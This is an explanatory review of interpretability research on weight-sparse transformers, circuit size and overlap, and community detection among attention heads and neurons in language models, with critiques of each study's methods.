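In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections without placing neurons in space. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They tightened this limit gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

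Gao and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. They trained masks with the model's weights fixed, much as Csordás and colleagues did, but these masks remove nodes instead of single weights. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one of the channels that carry information between layers. The masks set a removed node's activation to its average over the training data instead of to zero. The circuit for a task is the smallest set of nodes that reaches a target error.

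Circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss (the average error at predicting the next piece of text). The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. Switching off a circuit's nodes severely damaged performance on its task, so the model relies on them.

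Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict the model's mistakes. The model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. They expected a long list to dilute this average and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket, and it did.

Counting edges may make the circuits look simpler than counting nodes would. If every node in a layer of 20 connects to every node in another layer of 20, the circuit has 400 edges, while a sparse circuit with the same 40 nodes might have 25. Fewer edges still make a circuit easier to read, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability.

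Researchers also dispute whether the circuits show how the model really works. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits don't match the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that holding nodes at their averages is an imperfect test of whether they match.

### Explaining one weight at a time

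Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked what single weights do across all kinds of text. They set one weight to zero, found the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program $f$ that describes those places. They then measured how much of the weight's effect returned when it was active only where $f$ applied:

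$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{E_f - E_0}{E_{\text{off}} - E_0}.$$

$E_0$ is the error of the intact model, $E_{\text{off}}$ is the error with the weight off everywhere, and $E_f$ is the error with the weight on only where the description $f$ applies. If turning the weight off everywhere raises the error by 0.0010, and turning it back on where $f$ applies leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. A description passes if its recovery is at least 0.75, the recovery from turning the weight on only where $f$ does not apply is at most 0.25, and $f$ applies to no more than half of the text. The last condition rules out descriptions that fit almost everything.

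In the strictest test, a description of a weight had to hold up reliably on ten new samples of text. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 35% when the test used a single new sample. In a second sparse model, 9.6% passed the strictest test, compared with 1.5% in a dense model of the same design and 0.4% in Pythia-70m. A person can therefore describe many more of the weights in the sparse models, though still a minority. The descriptions cover when a weight matters, but not whether it belongs to a larger group with a common function.

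### Sparse, small-circuit and modular

Sparsity, small circuits and modularity are easy to confuse. A network is sparse if most of its weights are zero. It has small circuits if each task needs only a few nodes and edges. Its modularity depends on how all its connections are arranged.

A network can be sparse and have small circuits without being modular. Suppose seven hidden neurons each receive three of seven inputs, and any two hidden neurons share exactly one input. The list below shows one such arrangement.

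| Hidden neuron | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 1, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 5 | 2, 5, 7 |
| 6 | 3, 4, 7 |
| 7 | 3, 5, 6 |

Only 21 of the 49 possible connections exist. If each hidden neuron solves its own task, every circuit has four neurons, including inputs, and three connections. But all the circuits overlap, and even the best two-way split has an n-cut of 0.58.

The same 14 neurons could have 21 connections and form two groups with no connections between them. Three hidden neurons could each connect to the same three inputs, and the other four could each connect to a different three of the remaining four inputs. Every neuron would still have three connections, but the n-cut would be 0. Sparsity therefore doesn't determine modularity, even when every neuron has the same number of connections.

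The contrast is sharper in a larger version. With 273 inputs and 273 hidden neurons, each hidden neuron can be connected to 17 inputs so that any two hidden neurons share exactly one. Only 6% of the possible connections exist, but the eigenvalues show that every two-way split has an n-cut of at least 0.76. Conversely, two large, dense networks with no connections between them have an n-cut of 0, even if every task needs all the neurons in one of them.

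Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, measured all three properties in image-classifying transformers pruned after training. The n-cut of the dense model's perceptron blocks was 0.27 lower than that of shuffled copies. Removing 90% of the weights widened the gap to 1.03, so pruning made the wiring more modular relative to shuffled copies. But the circuits for individual image classes did not shrink. Among circuits that reproduced their models' decisions equally well, those in the dense model took up 15.0% of the nodes, and those in the main pruned models took up between 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points more.

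Pruning did not make the class circuits more separate either. Zhang counted the nodes that appeared in at least 90% of a model's class circuits. Relative to circuit size, this shared core was about as large after 70% pruning and about 11% larger after 90% pruning. The pruned circuits contained only a third to a ninth as many weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

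This shows that pruning a finished network can make its wiring more modular without reducing how many nodes its circuits use or how much they are shared. It doesn't contradict the results from Gao and colleagues, whose models were much sparser and could adapt to the limit throughout training.

The type of penalty also matters. In the multitask perceptrons of Shi and colleagues, L2 regularization left task-specific subnetworks that were larger and preserved less accuracy than those left by L1 regularization. Penalizing the square roots of the weights' magnitudes produced compact subnetworks, as L1 did. These results concern which tasks each weight serves, so they are evidence of functional modularity rather than of separate groups in the wiring.

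### Do the circuits of sparse transformers overlap?

Nobody appears to have published an n-cut or Q for a weight-sparse transformer. Gao and colleagues report neither, and they don't report how much the circuits for their 20 tasks overlap. They describe the circuits as disentangled because the circuits are compact, but 20 compact circuits could all share the same few nodes. They have released the models and circuits, so other researchers could measure the overlap and compare it with that of random circuits of the same sizes.

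The reported edge counts suggest that the circuits are closely tied to the rest of the model. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges, of which the circuit uses nine. The six channels in the bracket-counting circuit have 283 edges, although the simplified circuit needs only four. If each circuit were treated as a cluster, most of its edges would lead outside it. The n-cut depends on total edge weights, so it can't be calculated from these counts, and many of the outside edges may have little effect.

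The nearest measurement of overlap comes from Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They trained transformers in which 0% to 90% of the weights were zero to choose the next step in short logical proofs. Some proofs needed one rule, and others combined several. In the models that learned the combined proofs best, 66% or 84% of the nodes in a combined-proof circuit also appeared in at least one of the circuits for its single rules, depending on the training data.

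In a model with 75% of its weights at zero, removing the extra nodes reduced accuracy on combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task. Accuracy on single-rule proofs stayed above 99%, so the extra nodes were fairly specialized. The overlap in the remaining nodes is compatible with modularity, because a combined proof should reuse the parts that handle each rule. Comparing circuits for unrelated tasks would be a better test. The overlap figures also average over dense and sparse models, so they can't show whether sparsity reduces sharing.

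Such a test would need a carefully chosen measure of overlap. Sheng and Fu compared the ten most heavily used attention heads in a dense model with those in a sparse one and found an overlap of 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. But many heads had tied scores, and the procedure had broken ties by the heads' order in the model. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03.

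## Communities among attention heads in language models

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its output to them, so a layer can directly affect any later layer, not just the next one. Half of the layers are MLP layers, small perceptrons that process each token separately. The other half are attention layers, made up of heads that work in parallel and copy information from one token's stream to another's. GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied model, has 12 attention layers with 12 heads each.

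A graph of individual neurons fits this design poorly. A layer can read what any earlier layer wrote, so a graph with edges only between adjacent layers would miss most of the routes. The individual numbers in the stream aren't natural nodes either. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, doesn't change the model's behavior (ignoring the normalization steps between layers).

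For example, suppose two neurons write to a stream of two numbers and two later neurons read from it. The first writer and first reader use only the first number, the second writer and second reader use only the second, and all these weights are 1. If the stream's numbers are treated as nodes, the graph is two separate chains and has an n-cut of 0. If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, all eight possible connections have an absolute weight of 0.71, and the best two-way n-cut is 1. Multiplying the writers' weights by the readers' weights avoids this problem, because the first writer's effect is 1 on the first reader and 0 on the second both before and after the rotation.

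*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) groups the individual dimensions of the residual stream by their correlations and finds between 6 and 87 communities per layer. Rotating the stream could change these groups without changing the model's behavior. Attention heads are more reliable nodes for finding communities, because rotating the stream doesn't mix one head with another.

### Wiring and activity graphs

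In *Transformer Connectomics*, Li, Han and colleagues build two graphs of the same attention heads, one from the weights and one from activity. They borrow the approach from neuroscientists, who compare the brain's physical pathways with correlations in activity between regions.

Each head has two matrices that matter here. The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which tokens the head attends to, by matching a query from the current token with keys from the tokens it can see. The output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. An earlier head A can therefore affect a later head B through B's queries, its keys or the values it copies, and the structural edge adds up all three:

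$$SC(A \to B) = \lVert W_{OV}^A W_{QK}^B \rVert + \lVert W_{OV}^A (W_{QK}^B)^{\top} \rVert + \lVert W_{OV}^A W_{OV}^B \rVert,$$

where each norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The edge is heavy if A writes strongly in directions that B reads, and zero if B ignores everything A writes. Doubling a head's value weights and halving its output weights leaves $W_{OV}$ the same, so these edges avoid one form of the rescaling problem.

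Li and colleagues compute the functional edges by running GPT-2 Small on 100,000 tokens of varied text and recording the length of the vector that each head adds to the residual stream at each token. The edge between two heads is the correlation between their lengths. All heads read from the stream, so their lengths may correlate only because the stream's length varies. The main version therefore first removes the part of each head's length that the stream's length predicts. If two heads correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with the stream, the corrected value is (0.6 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or about 0.22.

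The correction is probably incomplete. The notation suggests that the stream's length is measured where it enters the first layer. If so, heads can still correlate because they share input that earlier layers added, and heads in the same layer do remain strongly correlated. The lengths also don't capture what the heads write, so two heads that add unrelated information at the same tokens look alike.

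### Communities and known structure

Li and colleagues set the negative functional edges to zero and apply the Louvain algorithm to the positive ones. The communities are therefore groups of heads that are active together, regardless of how they are wired.

They first tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads in groups of four. The heads in a group share key and value weights by design, and the researchers predicted before collecting any data that they would tend to fall in the same community. On average, 79.5% of a group's heads belonged to the same community, compared with 68.5% after shuffling heads within each layer. The gap is 16 standard deviations, but in absolute terms it is only the difference between 3.2 and 2.7 heads out of four. Because the shuffles keep heads in their layers, differences in depth can't explain the gap. The model's designers chose these groups,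 so the result shows that the method can detect known structure, but it doesn't show that training produces modules.

The test on GPT-2 Small used structure that formed during training. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had traced how the model answers "Mary" when a sentence first mentions Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The researchers replaced the activations of particular heads, measured the effect on the answer, and found a circuit of 26 heads in seven roles. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

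Li and colleagues compared these roles with the heads' communities. They measured agreement with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if a head's community gives no information about its role and 1 if communities and roles match exactly. Purity is the share of the 26 heads that are in the main community for their role.

| Comparison | Agreement | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, plain correlations | 0.41 | 0.85 |
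| Trained model, corrected for the stream | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Trained model, roles shuffled among the 26 heads | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |

Agreement is a better measure than purity, since purity would be 1 if every head were in a single community. Shuffled roles are a fairer baseline than random weights, because 26 heads in seven small categories will show some agreement by chance. The trained model's agreement is still clearly above that baseline.

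But the shuffles don't control for depth, and the roles occupy different depths. Counting layers from 0, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name are in layers 7 and 8, and the name movers are in layers 9 and 10. Cutting the model's 12 layers in half gives an agreement of about 0.43 with the seven roles and a purity of 0.96. Cutting them into three equal blocks gives an agreement of about 0.57. The communities therefore match the roles no better than a division by layer, which requires no measurement of activity. Shuffling roles only among heads at similar depths would show whether the communities carry any information about the roles beyond depth.

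The meaning of a perfect score is also unclear. All seven roles contribute to one task, so a module for that task should contain the whole circuit, but that grouping would have an agreement of 0.

### Choosing the number of communities

Another difficulty is how Li and colleagues choose a partition. They multiply the chance term in Q by an adjustable number, the resolution $\gamma$, try 16 values from 0.5 to 2, and keep the partition with the highest score, $Q(\gamma)$. For any fixed partition, $Q(\gamma)$ falls as $\gamma$ rises. So if Louvain finds the best partition each time, this rule will always select 0.5, the value that most favors large communities.

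At $\gamma = 0.5$, one community containing every head scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The paper reports a Q of only 0.176 for GPT-2 Small, so this can't be the maximum that the rule describes. It may instead be the ordinary Q of the chosen partition, with $\gamma = 1$. If so, the partition could have scored higher than the single community at $\gamma = 0.5$ only if one of its communities held at least 77% of the graph's volume. The community sizes would show whether one did.

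The same network with random weights had a Q of 0.008, so training changed the graph a great deal. This comparison doesn't show that the heads group together more than their total correlations would produce. Li and colleagues describe a degree-preserving null model that could test this, but report no result from it.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) weights each link between two heads in GPT-2 by the number of selected communication channels between them, from one to three. Of the 144 heads, 133 form a connected graph with 717 links, which Louvain divides into five communities with a modularity (Q) of 0.283. That value is unremarkable, because the best partition of a random graph with the same number of nodes and links would score somewhere between 0.25 and 0.3.

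The stability of the partition is better evidence. The partition changed only moderately across ten runs, and all five induction heads always shared a community. These heads continue repeated patterns by copying what came next the first time. If membership were random, five given heads would share a community about 0.3% of the time. Depth could again explain part of this, since heads with the same role are often in nearby layers. All three name movers copy names in the circuit, but the two in layer 9 were always grouped with the induction heads, while the one in layer 10 never was.

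### Heads that carry the same information

Heads that are active together may duplicate each other rather than work together on a sub-task. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured the same kind of head activity but separated two ways heads can share information. Redundant information is available from either head alone, while synergistic information is available only from both together. For example, a fact that depends on whether two heads' activity matches can't be determined from one head.

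In every model examined, the graph of redundancy was more modular than the graph of synergy, which had shorter paths between heads. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random heads, and disturbing the redundant heads reduced accuracy least. Correlation is closer to redundancy than to synergy, so communities built from correlations may group the heads that matter least to a model's performance.

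The GPT-2 circuit has such redundancy. When Wang and colleagues switched off all three name movers, other heads took over and the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5%. Backup heads like these can mask a community's function in a lesion test, just as duplicate clusters can.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, look for modules among MLP neurons rather than attention heads. They divide neurons and text samples together, so that each module contains neurons that are strongly active on its samples. Maximizing activity alone can produce one huge module and many tiny ones, so they multiply the activity measure by a score for balanced module sizes. Their method beat k-means and spectral clustering on this combined score, as expected, since only their method optimizes it. Every neuron also has to join one of a preset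 number of modules, so the method would return modules even from shuffled activity. Comparing the scores for real and shuffled activity would better indicate how modular the models are.

### How well wiring predicts activity

Li and colleagues also compare the two head graphs directly, correlating the structural edge with the functional edge for every pair of heads in different layers. The overall correlation was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, structural edges account for only about 0.6% of the variation in functional edges.

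The relationship between wiring and activity was stronger within some parts of the models. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.20 in both the middle and final thirds of the layers. In Pythia-160M, which has the same number of layers and heads, it was 0.40 in the first third and −0.07 in the last. In Llama, it fell from 0.173 in the first third to 0.104 in the middle and 0.011 in the last. Training can therefore produce quite different relationships in models of the same size.

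The overall value can be near zero even when the values within the thirds are positive, because most pairs (73% in GPT-2 Small) join heads from different thirds and count only toward the overall value. If pairs of distant heads often have heavy structural edges but weakly correlated activity, they can cancel the relationship found among closer heads.

These low correlations may also reflect flaws in the edges. A structural edge measures how strongly one head *could* affect another, but models may rarely use some of the strongest connections. *Talking Heads* (2024) found that pairs of heads known to interact don't reliably have higher composition scores than random pairs. These scores are a normalized version of the products Li and colleagues use.

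In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) tested how well composition scores pick out 36 heads in GPT-2 Small with known roles, most of them from the same circuit. They ranked pairs of heads by score and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which would be about 0.25 for a random ranking. Composition scores averaged only 0.265. Their alternative, which measures how many directions one head writes and the other reads, regardless of strength, averaged 0.395. Repeating the structure-function comparison with these edges would show how much of the weak relationship comes from using composition scores.

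The activity measure could also miss real influence. When one head changes another's queries, it changes where the second head attends, but not necessarily how much that head writes. This is how the circuit reduces the name movers' attention to "John". Inhibition can also make two heads negatively correlated even though the structural edge between them is heavy.

Both graphs leave out the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could no longer do the name task when they removed all the MLP layers after the first, so heads may depend heavily on routes that neither graph includes. Even a high correlation between wiring and activity wouldn't prove that one head influences another, since both heads may respond to the same earlier input.

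### Starting from tasks

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of distinct functions. The researchers started with tasks and looked for the neurons those tasks need. They gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, a division based on separate networks in the human brain.

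Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues estimate an MLP neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two problems by how sensitive the model's answer is to that neuron. They keep the top 0.1% of neurons for each task.

The average overlap between these sets was 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In a model with a million MLP neurons, each task would have 1,000 top neurons. If the overlap is the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one of the two sets, two tasks would share about 230 neurons within a domain and 58 across domains. Two random sets would share about one. Two tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different top neurons, but even tasks in different domains share far more than random sets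 would.

Lesions separated the domains more sharply. Replacing the activations of one task's top neurons with those from the alternative problems reduced accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by an average of 25.9 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points for tasks in other domains. The table shows the averages by domain.

| Domain of the lesioned neurons | Loss in same domain | Loss in other domains |
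|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Depth doesn't explain this separation, because the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. Shared vocabulary doesn't seem to be enough to explain it either. In the much weaker GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, the neurons for language were separate from the rest, but those for the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. Some of the overlap within domains must come from near-duplicate tasks, such as the same arithmetic in digits and in words. However, different kinds of task in one domain also shared more neurons than tasks from different domains did.

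This is good evidence of specialization, but it doesn't establish structural modularity. Han and colleagues choose neurons by their effects and do not measure whether neurons for the same domain connect more strongly to each other than to other neurons. Their method also lets neurons serve several tasks or none, so the result is not a partition of the model.

Other work finds less separation. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for five tasks involving linguistic form with circuits for five involving the use of language, such as reasoning. The circuits for form didn't overlap especially strongly, which is evidence against a single language module. They were more alike in the tasks they could perform, so circuits with different parts may still have similar abilities.

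Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied much coarser units. They pruned three models of the Llama family on different datasets to estimate which components mattered for which skills, then linked components that served similar skills. The communities of components found by the Louvain method had distinct mixtures of skills, but communities of skills didn't match standard categories such as memory and social cognition.

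They also tested whether the communities were useful for training. Fine-tuning only the community associated with a set of skills changed its weights more than fine-tuning an equal number of random components changed theirs, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Fine-tuning every component worked best. The coarse units may explain part of the conflict with Han and colleagues' results, because a component can contain neurons for several domains even if few individual neurons serve more than one.
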